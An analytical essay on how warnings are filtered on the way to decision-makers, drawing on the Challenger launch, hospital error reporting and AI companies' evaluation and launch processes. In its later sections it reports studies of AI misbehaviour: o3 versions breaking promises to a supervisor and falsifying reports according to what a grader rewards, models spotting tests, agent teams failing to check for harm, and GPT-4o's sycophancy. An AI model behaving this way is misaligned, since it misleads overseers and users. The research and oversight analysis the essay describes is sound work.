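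Suppression can also make the remaining warnings less reliable. A manager who understands the tests may suppress the serious findings and let the trivial ones through to look conscientious. If he suppresses nine-tenths of the true warnings and half of the false alarms, the chance of a flaw after a warning falls to 31%. So the case for giving a rare warning full weight is strong when the people who might suppress it are frightened or busy, and weaker when they are skilful and want to mislead.

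The executive could work out how much to trust a clean report if she knew what share of warnings had been suppressed, but she can't infer that share from how often warnings reach her. With no suppression, 26% of reports should be warnings. If only 13% are, it seems that half have been suppressed, but she would get the same 13% if nobody suppressed any and fewer than 4% of models were flawed. The chance of a flaw after a clean report would be 12.6% in the first case and 0.4% in the second. An AI company also releases far too few major models to measure even the 13% with any confidence.

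If she half-trusts every report, she will delay sound models from honest teams and still launch some flawed ones from the others. A better remedy is to make suppression visible. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* distinguishes models in which people can say anything without penalty from models in which they can withhold evidence but cannot lie. When the receiver knows that evidence exists and that the sender could show it, she can treat a refusal as bad news, which gives him a strong reason to disclose it. Suppression works in the example because a suppressed warning looks just like a clean test. If the team had to hand over the full results every time, she would notice a gap.

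### Choosing the rosier estimate

The effect of selection is also easy to calculate. Suppose two unbiased evaluators estimate how safe a model is. Their errors are independent and follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with the same standard deviation, a measure of the errors' typical size. The chief executive believes the more hopeful estimate.

The higher of two numbers equals their average plus half the gap between them. The average of two unbiased estimates is correct in the long run, so the higher one is too high by half the gap on average. The gap averages 1.13 standard deviations, so if the chief executive accepts the higher estimate, she overestimates the model's safety by 0.56 standard deviations on average. If she picks the most hopeful of five, the average overestimate is 1.16 standard deviations.

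Suppose the safeguards really fail in 6% of attempts, and the evaluators' errors have a standard deviation of two percentage points. The more hopeful of two evaluators will report 4.9% on average, and the most hopeful of five will report 3.7%. Asking more evaluators therefore makes the answer worse if a leader believes only the most hopeful one. Averaging their answers would remove this bias, and with five evaluators it would also cut the typical error by more than half.

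Real evaluators often share data and assumptions, so their estimates lie closer together and picking the more favourable one exaggerates less. If there are two evaluators and half of the variance in their errors comes from a common source, the exaggeration falls from 0.56 to 0.40 standard deviations. The common error remains, and choosing between the estimates cannot reveal it. Hitler, for example, could not have discovered the mistake Kesselring and Rommel shared about the Balkans by choosing between them.

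Promoting the hopeful evaluator differs slightly from believing one hopeful report, because some of his optimism may have been luck. If half of the variance in such estimates comes from lasting differences in temperament or method and the rest from chance, his next report will be too favourable by only 0.28 standard deviations. But the bias will recur in every report he writes, and he will be unaware of it.

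A leader who has both reports can correct for her own preference by averaging them, without knowing how large the bias is. She usually cannot do this after appointing one candidate to test the model, because she then has only one estimate, from a man who sincerely believes it. To correct that estimate, she would need to know how many candidates she had considered, how much their estimates would have differed, and how much their hopefulness had influenced her choice. She is unlikely to have good figures for any of these, and people are particularly bad at judging the last about themselves.

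## Evidence of filtering in ordinary organisations

In most of the economists' models, people slant a report because they gain something by it. The psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser suspected that people avoid passing on bad news even when they gain nothing. In an experiment they published in 1970, students waiting for another participant learned that his family had telephoned with news for him. Some heard that the news was very good and others that it was very bad. When he arrived, students were less likely to tell him that the news was bad than that it was good. Rosen and Tesser called this the MUM effect, from keeping "mum about undesirable messages".

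The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect* reports that the experiment was designed to exclude the more obvious explanations. The messenger did not work with the recipient, had no connection with the news, and could expect no obvious reward or punishment for delivering it.

People sometimes hold back bad news even from someone they will never meet. *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown* (1979) describes an experiment in which researchers "lost" postcards on public transport in London, Paris, Madrid, Geneva and Frankfurt. Finders returned more of the cards that carried good news, but only when the message was important, and the pattern did not appear in Madrid. This is a problem for organisations because important messages are the ones they most need to receive.

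*It's More Than Self-Presentation* reports an experiment in which 309 people were more reluctant to give bad news than good, and the channel they used made no difference. If they were reluctant because they wanted to look suitably sorry in front of the recipient, they should have minded less when they could send a text message or an email. The results fitted a private fear of distressing the recipient better than a concern for appearances. Keitel gave a similar reason for his silence in 1938, saying he had wanted to spare both Hitler and the army chiefs.

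### Ambition, trust and silence at work

William Read (1962), in *Upward Communication in Industrial Hierarchies*, studied 52 pairs of managers and their immediate superiors in three American companies. He asked both which problems in the subordinate's job were the most difficult, and treated agreement as a sign that the subordinate had been reporting accurately. The more a subordinate wanted promotion, the less the two agreed (a moderate correlation of −0.41), and the link was stronger when the subordinate did not trust his superior.

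Read's measure cannot show that anyone hid anything, since an ambitious manager may sincerely see his job differently. Charles O'Reilly and Karlene Roberts came closer to observing filtering in three laboratory experiments, published in 1974 as *Information Filtration in Organizations*. Participants chose which items of information to send to a superior, a subordinate or a peer. They tended to send favourable items upwards and hold back unfavourable ones, especially from a superior they did not trust.

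Recent research also suggests that fear is only one reason for keeping quiet. Dalhousie University's *Silence speaks volumes* (2024) reports a week-by-week study of employees. Anxious employees kept quiet to protect themselves, and depressed employees because they thought speaking up would achieve nothing. Anxiety and depression had less effect on silence in weeks when others had welcomed what the employee said. Employees can therefore stay silent even under a boss who never punishes anyone, if she never acts on what they tell her.

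Lainidi, Johnson, Griffin and colleagues (2025), in *Associations between burnout, employee silence and voice*, combined 84 studies covering 34,975 people and found that burnout was more closely linked to silence than to how much people spoke up. The evidence mostly concerns emotional exhaustion and does not measure how much bad news failed to reach managers. It is also unclear how far exhaustion causes silence rather than resulting from it.

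### Why better hospital units recorded more errors

In the 1990s Amy Edmondson, a researcher at Harvard, studied errors in giving patients drugs. *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (Edmondson, 1996) reported that, across eight hospital units, the detected error rate was higher where staff thought more highly of their nurse manager and their unit. She had expected units with better leadership and teamwork to make fewer errors.

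She explained that the detected rate depends both on how many errors people make and on how willing they are to report them. She thought willingness might matter more where errors have serious consequences. Suppose nurses on one ward make 20 errors in a month and report 15, while nurses on another make 40 and report 8. A hospital director who sees only the reports will praise the second ward, although it makes twice as many errors. If the director then reprimands the first ward, its nurses will probably learn to report less.

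Managers treated mistakes quite differently from unit to unit. In the stricter units, managers tended to wear business suits, and one nurse said that after an error she "was made to feel like a two-year-old", according to Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill*. In the more open units, managers often wore scrubs and discussed their own mistakes with the staff. Detected errors rose almost linearly with a unit's openness, according to the same article. These differences appeared within the same hospital, so a hospital-wide policy of openness would not have guaranteed that every unit was open.

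The study covered only eight units, and some of the open ones may actually have made more errors. It is better evidence that a low count of reported errors is ambiguous than that a high count is a good sign. To tell whether a unit with few reported errors is safe or is underreporting, the director would need a count that does not depend on what the nurses choose to report.

### The night before the Challenger launch

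NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger on 28 January 1986 is unusually well documented, because a presidential commission under William Rogers questioned nearly everyone involved. The contractor Morton Thiokol built the shuttle's two booster rockets in segments, with rubber O-rings to seal the joints against hot gas. On several earlier flights, the gas had eroded a ring or leaked past it. The worst leak had occurred in January 1985, on the coldest launch until then, when the rings were at 53°F (12°C) by Thiokol's calculation.

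A shuttle launch needed approval at several levels. Thiokol certified its boosters to Lawrence Mulloy, the booster manager at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, who reported to Stanley Reinartz. Above them were Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle programme (Level II), and Jesse Moore, the head of space flight (Level I).

On the afternoon of 27 January, forecasters expected the temperature at the launch site in Florida to fall to the low twenties Fahrenheit (about −6°C) overnight. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* records the next events almost hour by hour. Thiokol's engineers were alarmed and explained their concern to Marshall by telephone at 5.45 p.m. Reinartz's deputy, Judson Lovingood, heard them recommend a delay and advised Reinartz to alert Aldrich. Reinartz, who was on the same call, thought they were only raising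 questions and did not alert Aldrich.

A longer call began at 8.45 p.m. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended against launching with the O-rings below 53°F. Roger Boisjoly, one of his engineers, explained that cold rubber would be harder and might seal too slowly. When NASA asked him to quantify the danger, he said he could not. Someone pointed out that gas had also leaked past a ring on a launch at 75°F. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against Thiokol's advice. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule the night before a launch. He later agreed that he might have said the rule could keep the shuttle on the ground until April.

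Joe Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster programme, asked for five minutes to talk privately, but the discussion lasted half an hour. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson went through the evidence again with sketches and photographs, and stopped when they realised they were not getting through. Jerald Mason, the senior Thiokol manager in the room, asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason, Lund, Kilminster and a fourth manager then decided to recommend the launch. Lund testified that Thiokol had always had to prove to Marshall that it was ready to fly, but that evening it had tried unsuccessfully to prove that the boosters would fail.

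At about 11 p.m. Kilminster read out the new recommendation. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Boisjoly left feeling "badly defeated", but he told the Commission that he had had his say and that managers were entitled to decide.

Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, went on arguing with Mulloy and Reinartz after the call. According to the Commission's chronology, he gave three reasons to cancel the launch: the O-rings, ice on the launch pad, and a storm at sea that was keeping ships from the area where the boosters would come down. The two men told him they would pass on his concerns as advice. They telephoned Aldrich at about 11.30 and discussed the ships and the ice, but not the O-rings.

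Challenger took off at 11.38 the next morning, when it was 36°F (2°C), according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. It broke up 73 seconds later, and all seven people on board died.

| Who | Position | What they knew before the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Boisjoly and Thompson | Thiokol engineers | They had objected and had not changed their minds |
| Mason, Lund and Kilminster | Thiokol managers | The engineers' full case |
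| Mulloy and Reinartz | Managers at Marshall | Thiokol's first recommendation, its reversal and McDonald's objections |
| William Lucas | Director of Marshall, outside the launch chain | Some people at Thiokol had first advised against launching below 53°F, but the matter was settled |
| Aldrich | Level II | Nothing about Thiokol's objection |
| Moore | Level I | Nothing about Thiokol's objection |

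The top officials had also missed earlier warnings. After a flight in 1985 showed serious erosion, NASA placed a formal constraint on further launches, and Mulloy waived it six times in a row before Challenger. Neither Aldrich nor Moore knew of the constraint or the waivers. Aldrich later searched the records and found some concern about the erosion in an early review, but later reviews mentioned only another instance that was "not of concern". Marshall did not class the erosion as an anomaly, so it never entered the log that would have brought it to Aldrich's office. The Rogers Commission wrote that as the problems grew, NASA "minimized" them in briefings and reports.

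The Commission thought it highly unlikely that the officials would have launched if they had known all the facts. The launch director said the same of himself and his colleagues, but he was speaking after seven people had died. Lucas's behaviour raises some doubt. He knew at 5 a.m. about the 53°F recommendation, but he had also seen Kilminster's signed approval, and he told nobody. Aldrich might well have gone ahead too if he had heard the same reassuring version. He probably would have stopped the launch only if he had known that the engineers still objected.

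### The engineers' odds and the managers' odds

The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, asked people at NASA and its contractors how likely the shuttle was to fail. He wrote in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the report, that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights, whereas the managers' figure implied one loss in about 300 years of daily launches.

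Estimates of the chance that a main engine would fail differed by employer as well as by rank. Engineers at Marshall put it at 1 in 300, and their managers put it at 1 in 100,000. Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines, put it at 1 in 10,000, while an independent engineer who advised NASA thought 1 or 2 in 100 was reasonable.

Feynman wrote that managers exaggerated the shuttle's reliability "to the point of fantasy", but he left open whether they did so for outsiders or for themselves. His discussion of the O-rings suggests that they partly believed their own claims. On a cold flight in January 1985, gas had eroded a ring to a depth of a third of its radius. Tests had shown that a ring failed only when it was cut to a depth of a full radius, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the rings were not designed to erode at all. He argued that a new bridge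 with a crack a third of the way through a beam has no safety factor, even if it is still standing.

### Vaughan's explanation

The sociologist Diane Vaughan began studying the Challenger disaster because it looked like a typical case of misconduct, in which managers had broken the rules to keep to a schedule. She told Columbia Magazine that she changed her mind after reading the original documents. In *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998), she argues that the managers followed NASA's rules, including those on what to report upwards, and that nobody deliberately hid the danger.

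She calls what happened the normalization of deviance. When a booster came back damaged, engineers and managers first treated the damage as a new risk. Then they studied it, found a local cause, fixed it and concluded that the remaining risk was acceptable. Most of the following flights showed no damage, which seemed to confirm their judgment. When worse damage appeared, they compared it with the damage they had already accepted. Over several years they came to accept damage that nobody had expected when the shuttle first flew.

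Top officials could not easily correct them, because the shuttle had 60 million components and reviewers depended on the people who worked on each part to tell them which parts mattered. Vaughan uses the term "structural secrecy" for the way specialisation, distance and summaries conceal a problem without anyone intending it.

Vaughan thinks the same habits shaped the final call. NASA expected numbers, but Thiokol's engineers had prepared their charts in a hurry, and NASA's managers found mistakes in them. After the disaster, two of the Commission's investigators plotted damage against temperature for all the launches and found a clear relationship. Nobody had drawn that chart on the night of the call. According to Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, the statistician Edward Tufte has argued that it would probably have changed the decision. Vaughan also found that all but one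 of Thiokol's engineers left the call expecting more damage to the boosters, not a catastrophe.

*The Challenger Accident*, a chapter in a history of Marshall, supports her view that the managers were sincere. Two Marshall engineers, Leon Ray and John Miller, warned in 1978 that the joint could fail catastrophically, and in 1979 they called the design "completely unacceptable". Their managers gave more weight to a series of successful test firings. Ray told investigators that he felt at ease telephoning anybody at Marshall, whatever their rank, and did not describe a frightened organisation.

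Discounting one warning can weaken the next. In 1980 a NASA committee recommended test firings at temperatures from 40 to 90°F, but NASA flew the first shuttle without carrying out that programme. Boisjoly had been trying since October 1985 to get data on how well the O-rings sprang back into shape. When he could not quantify his concern in January 1986, his listeners treated the missing data as a weakness in his argument.

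### Filtering without concealment

Vaughan's account explains several facts that deliberate concealment does not. Mulloy and Reinartz told Lucas, the director of their centre, about Thiokol's concern both before and after the call. Their choice of what to tell Aldrich followed NASA's launch criteria, which covered the weather where the ships were waiting but not the temperature of the joints. After the disaster, Mulloy still maintained that the O-rings had been a matter for his level of management. Even Boisjoly had accepted some O-ring erosion, and one of his charts that night included the reasons for continuing to fly in normal conditions.

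The Commission's account fits the last evening better. Thiokol's engineers did not think a launch in such cold was normal, and said so. The Commission concluded that their managers overruled them at Marshall's urging, to accommodate a major customer. Mason denied that Marshall's remarks had made much difference to him, but Boisjoly felt the pressure, and Lund said he had never before heard such comments from Marshall. Vaughan also says that people at the other sites did not know Thiokol's engineers still objected. This is true of the objections of Boisjoly and Thompson, who were in Utah, but McDonald was arguing with Mulloy and Reinartz face to face.

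The rules do not fully explain Aldrich's ignorance either. Lovingood worked under the same rules and thought that Aldrich should know. Aldrich testified that the programme required managers to bring critical problems to him, and supposed that Marshall had not thought this one significant enough. That is probably the simplest explanation. But leaving out an unwelcome finding, as Mulloy and Reinartz did, is still filtering, however sincerely they believed they had dealt with it. Kesselring disagreed with Rommel at least as strongly in March 1943, but he sent Rommel's warning to the high command along with his own objections.

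Vaughan doubts that punishing managers prevents such accidents, because people who think they are following the rules do not expect punishment. The managers' successors will also inherit the same schedule and summaries. NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003, after a piece of insulating foam hit its wing during launch. The investigators' report echoed the findings on Challenger, but it is not entirely independent support for Vaughan's theory, because the investigating board had invited her to join.

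## How an evaluation result reaches a launch decision

Thiokol's engineers had one evening to make their case, but an AI company's evaluators may have days or weeks. They choose tests, decide how hard to push the model, score its answers and compare the score with a threshold. Someone then summarises the result, colleagues review the summary, executives decide whether to launch, and the company publishes a system card. At every step, someone can make the result look a little better without saying anything false.

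### Choosing the tests and scoring them

The company first must decide whether a model needs testing. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), staff normally assess a new frontier model for dangerous abilities before its first external release. They repeat the full assessment for a later version only if it is meaningfully more capable and they believe the increase could undermine their earlier reasons for accepting the risk. Lighter checks help them decide. If they judge an update to be minor, they do not produce a full set of results for it.

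The choice of tests matters too. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), testers start with automated tests that measure stand-ins for a dangerous ability, such as answering questions about laboratory problems. Slower studies, such as laboratory experiments or attacks by human experts, may follow. OpenAI reasonably wants tests that keep up with its frequent releases, but a team in a hurry can leave out a slow test that might have revealed a more serious risk.

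Evaluators then have to draw out the model's abilities, a step called elicitation. They can let the model reason in writing before it answers, give it several attempts and keep the best, connect it to software tools, or use a version that rarely refuses. A determined attacker would try much of this, so an evaluator who does less of it can make the model look safer than it is.

Anthropic (2026), in the public log of changes to its framework, admits that some of its 2024 evaluations lacked basic techniques of this kind. It thought the risk that it had seriously underestimated the models was low, and its internal report had disclosed the gaps. In the same period, its evaluators finished a round three days late because they were improving their elicitation. Anthropic then lengthened the interval between rounds from three months to six to avoid rushed work.

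Scoring involves judgment as well. The model may break into a network but take too long, or succeed only after a tester restarts a crashed program. Evaluators have good reasons to throw out faulty runs. But if they look harder for faults in the model's successes than in its failures, the score will fall even though they can justify every exclusion.

### From a score to a system card

OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" for its automated tests in advance, but it uses "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, including how sound the tests were, to decide whether a model has reached a dangerous level. It needs some judgment because a bad test can raise a false alarm. This is risky because people notice flaws more readily in a test whose result they dislike.

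Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds that a model should cross before it reaches a critical level. When a model crosses one, staff may conclude that it is still far from the critical level and that the risk is acceptable. They may then change the threshold. This is sensible if the alert was too sensitive, but the next model with the same score may not trigger one.

In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that it was getting harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research, and that the assessments had become more subjective than it would like. It decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but also wrote a separate report on sabotage risk to avoid relying on that judgment alone.

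Further testing can also lead to a more severe risk rating. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that the company's upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. OpenAI ran more evaluations, and two weeks later its *Path to Astra* concluded that the model had reached that level. Astra was the first OpenAI model to receive that rating, which required the company to use stronger safeguards.

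The wording of the summary matters most when a result is close. "We found no evidence that the model crossed the threshold" and "We could not rule out that it did" may both be true of the same test, but an executive will probably worry more about the second. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), written to meet Californian and European law, explains that the company has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold because it could not rule this out. Under such a rule the wording matters less, as long as the summary mentions the doubt.

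Reviewers may then ask the authors to support their claims. If they ask only about the alarming claims, the authors will tone those down and leave the reassuring ones alone. Lund faced the same one-sided burden of proof when he had to show that the boosters would fail.

Executives who read a complete report and launch anyway may be discounting its findings or exercising sound judgment. The system card usually appears with the model, too late to change the launch decision. But the evaluators know that customers and journalists will read it, so they may start writing for those readers before the executives have seen a draft.

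### How 56% becomes "below threshold"

Suppose a company tests whether a new model can break into office networks without human help. The test has 100 tasks, and the company has promised stronger safeguards for any model that solves at least 50. The model solves 56 tasks when given ten attempts at each.

The team gave the previous model only five attempts, so it reports the five-attempt figure, 53, for a fair comparison. A tester then finds that solutions to five of the tasks are online. The model solved all five and may have memorised the answers, so the team drops those tasks. In three of the remaining successes, a tester had restarted a crashed program. The threshold concerns a model working without human help, so the team counts these as failures.

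| Choice | Reason | Tasks solved | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten attempts at each task | Closer to what a patient attacker would do | 56 of 100 | 56.0% |
| Five attempts instead of ten | Comparison with the previous model | 53 of 100 | 53.0% |
| Drop five tasks | The model may have memorised the solutions | 48 of 95 | 50.5% |
| Count three successes as failures | A tester had helped | 45 of 95 | 47.4% |

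The manager's summary reads "47%, below the threshold", which is true. Any two of the three choices alone would have left the score at 50% or above. The summary omits the 56% and the margin of error, which is about ten percentage points either way with so few tasks.

Dropping the memorised tasks was probably right, because they reveal little about how the model would do against a new target. The restarts are debatable, since an attacker would restart a crashed program too. Reporting only five attempts was the weakest choice, because the threshold is about what an attacker could do, and an attacker can keep trying. It does allow a fair comparison with the old model.

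The team also checked the successes more carefully than the failures. If it had checked the failures as carefully, it might have found six tasks that were impossible because of a fault in the test. Without those tasks, the score would have been 45 of 89, or 50.6%, and the model would have been over the threshold again.

An outsider could not tell from this one report whether the team was biased. If each choice were as likely to raise the score as to lower it, all three would lower it one time in eight. But if the team made three such choices at each of four launches and all 12 lowered the score, chance would be a poor explanation, since it would produce that result only about once in 4,000 times. Real choices are not random, and some tests mostly have faults that inflate the score, so an unbiased team correcting them would also tend to lower it. But a company that kept a list of such choices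 could at least notice the pattern.

### Who recommends, who decides and who can overrule

What happens to the 47% depends on the company's safety framework. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is at version 3.4. OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*), but still applied it to Astra on 1 September.

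| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 3.4, 8 July 2026 | 2, 15 April 2025 | 3.1, 17 April 2026 |
| Who assesses the risk or recommends | Staff experts, with comments from colleagues | The Safety Advisory Group, a group of company leaders | Staff, with outside experts as needed |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | "OpenAI Leadership" | "The appropriate governance function" |
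| Who can overrule | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve in one special case | A committee of the board can delay a release | No named person or body |

At Anthropic, staff experts draft a Risk Report and colleagues criticise it. The report and the criticism go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy. These two decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do with the model. They then send everything, including the criticism, to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects some of the directors. If NASA had had a rule like this, Aldrich would have received the engineers' objections along with Thiokol's approval.

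One gap in the rule is that the board and the trust normally hear about a decision only after the two officers have made it. Another is that Anthropic writes Risk Reports every three to six months, not for every launch. Between reports, it publishes a separate risk analysis of a new public model only if it judges the model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed.

Anthropic no longer ties its decisions to fixed levels of protection. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company originally promised to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. Since February 2026 it has instead called for a strong argument that a model is safe, and it says it cannot specify in advance which tests will settle that question. In the invented example, neither a 47% nor a 56% result would automatically trigger a decision. Evaluators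 would have less reason to aim for a result just under a threshold, but a worried employee would have no threshold to cite.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group could accept the 47% and recommend no further action, or it could ask for a deeper study. The group tries to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while reducing severe risks. The company's leadership can reject those recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions. OpenAI (2025) says the committee can delay a release until safety concerns are resolved.

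The directors also have a legal reason to use that power. OpenAI made commitments to the attorneys general of California and Delaware in return for permission to restructure. According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), these commitments require directors to consider only the company's mission in safety and security decisions, not shareholders' financial interests. Of the three companies, OpenAI therefore gives its directors the most explicit power to stop a launch. But a director who had seen only "47%, below the threshold" would have no reason to use it.

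At Google DeepMind, a result of 47% would be below the alert threshold and would probably lead to no special response. At 56%, staff would have to assess how close the model was to the critical level, and might add safeguards or change the threshold. If the model reached that level, the "appropriate governance function" would have to accept the remaining risk before an external release. Google DeepMind refers to safety reviews and escalation procedures but does not identify this function. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, calls the governance section thin. An outsider cannot tell whether the people who decide also run the product, though they may be careful and independent.

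### Dates, rivals, shares and access

Anthropic writes that its safety goals "can be at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities". A release date can create this conflict. Suppose the evaluators expect the finished model 20 days before launch, but it arrives 12 days late and the launch date stays the same. With only eight days left, they may make five attempts at each task instead of ten, even though nobody has cancelled a test or asked for a better result. They could save time by testing an earlier version, but the finished model may be more capable.

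A rival's launch affects both the schedule and the argument about risk. If a similar model is already on sale, withholding a new one may prevent little harm. All three companies make some allowance for this:

- Google DeepMind may count rivals' models, and how well their makers have protected them, when it judges whether the risk from misuse is acceptable.
- OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable protection. It must judge that this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, admit the change publicly, and stay more protective than the rival.
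- Anthropic may use the argument too, but if it plays a major role in a decision, the board and the trust must approve the Risk Report. This is the special case in the table.

The argument that a company's own model adds little to the danger is strongest for the second company to launch. If several companies all expect the others to go first, each may relax its protections, and each may be right about its own model. Anthropic has the opposite worry, that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace. Both worries are reasonable, so a higher level of approval makes sense when a launch depends on this argument.

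Owning shares in the company can influence an evaluator even when nobody puts pressure on her. Suppose her shares are worth $1 million. A six-week delay would reduce their value by 2%, or $20,000, while a serious accident would reduce it by 30%, or $300,000. If the delay would prevent the accident, she gains financially by asking for it only if she thinks the chance of an accident is above about 7%. At 5% she would be financially better off saying nothing, although a 5% chance of a serious accident is very high for the public. A bonus for launching on time would raise the 7% threshold.

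Anthropic excludes outside reviewers who have a financial interest in the company or whose superiors do. It cannot easily apply the same rule to the staff experts who draft its reports, since they work for the company. The restriction on OpenAI's directors likewise does not cover the people who run the tests.

Evaluators also depend on the people who build the model for early access, a version that does not refuse dangerous requests, computing time, and engineers' help in explaining odd results. A product team that resents the last delay can put pressure on evaluators without threatening them, by answering messages slowly and giving their requests a low priority. An evaluator who expects to need the team's help again soon may then decide that a doubtful finding is not worth a quarrel.

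### Reports that AI systems help to write

AI systems can already do part of an evaluator's work, such as reading transcripts and scoring answers. Anthropic expects that once AI can automate AI research, it may also do much of the analysis behind risk assessments. Anthropic recommends that developers then account for the possibility that an AI system has manipulated the evidence.

An AI system's training may have taught it to please whoever grades its work, even though it has no shares or career to protect. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, an automated grader scores the results, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model trained this way does what the grader rewards when that conflicts with what its developers want.

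Researchers took early and late versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a single training run without safety training, and trained copies of each on thousands of invented documents. Some copies learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty. Others learned the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish its task only by breaking the promise.

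| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In a second test, closer to the case of a softened report, the model had to falsify figures in a regulatory report or face bad consequences. Here too, the late version's honesty depended much more on what it believed the grader wanted. It behaved rather like the employee in Prendergast's model of yes-men. A company that trained a model to write summaries by having managers rate the drafts would be rewarding whatever managers like to read.

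The experiment used short tasks and did not involve summaries of safety evaluations, and a version of o3 without safety training may behave quite differently from a released model. The late version broke its promise about as often before it had seen any of the documents, so the 87% does not show that they made it less honest. The striking result is that it became much more honest when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty.

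An AI-written report could also leave out a danger because no one had looked for it. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) had Claude models build a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 a patient, which was impossible. Either one AI agent did all the work or a manager agent divided it among eight others.

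With the most capable model, Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and five or less for the remaining two. The teams were less likely to test the finished program, to notice harm, and to try to fix harm they noticed. Across all the models, the single agent's advantage was 24 points, and it fell to four when the researchers adjusted for these three differences.

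A company might give one agent the biology tests, another the cybersecurity tests and a third the summary. Every part of the report could be accurate even though no agent had assessed whether the whole model was safe to release. This would be a new form of what Vaughan calls structural secrecy. In the experiment, having the agents review each other's work did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole program and have the manager write down the safety requirements at the start.

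However, Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, and the agents wrote programs and consulting proposals, not evaluation reports. In another task, recommending news articles, Mythos Preview's teams did almost as well as the single agent, and the three behaviours explained the gap less clearly. The researchers also used a Claude model to judge from the transcripts whether the agents had tested the program and noticed harm.

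A company could check an AI that writes its evaluation summaries more easily than it could check a human author. It could give the model the same test results many times, name a different reader as the grader each time, and see whether the conclusion changed. Consistent conclusions would not prove that the model ignores who is grading it, because Højmark and colleagues found that models sometimes recognise such a set-up as a test and choose the answer they think the testers want.

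## What is known about pressure on AI evaluation teams

The best-documented case of an AI company overruling its own testers is OpenAI's release of a sycophantic update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week, according to OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. By 27 April the company could see that something was wrong, and the next day it began restoring the previous version.

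### Testers against user ratings

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week after the launch, describes how the update got through review. Automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour generally looked good. The safety tests mostly checked whether a malicious user could do direct harm with the model. A small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. But some of the experienced OpenAI staff who test each new model by talking to it said that this one "felt" slightly off.

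These testers did not name sycophancy as a problem, and some were more worried about the model's changed tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but its launch process did not test for it. The company therefore had to choose between favourable numbers and the testers' vague concerns, and it now says that relying on the numbers was "the wrong call".

OpenAI made two mistakes. It had not run a test that might have measured what made its testers uneasy, and it then discounted their unease. Nobody seems to have hidden that unease, since OpenAI describes weighing it against the other results. But OpenAI writes only that "we" decided, so an outsider cannot tell whether a senior executive heard from the testers or read one line about them in a summary.

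The favourable numbers were also less independent of the training than they looked. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believes that this and other changes weakened the training signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The trial with users then measured the same kind of ratings, among other things, so a model that had learned to please users was likely to do well. The expert testers were judging something else, which was a good reason to give their opinion more weight.

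OpenAI's decision has a fair defence. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, points out that odd models are common and that it is hard to work out what is wrong with one. OpenAI had perhaps hundreds of signals to check, and nearly all of them apart from the testers' concerns looked fine. The testers were in much the same position as Boisjoly, the Thiokol engineer who could not quantify his concern about the O-rings. OpenAI's account does not give the figure needed to judge whether it should have listened, which is how often its testers feel that a good model is slightly off. If they feel this about every second update, a company that always deferred to them would release very little.

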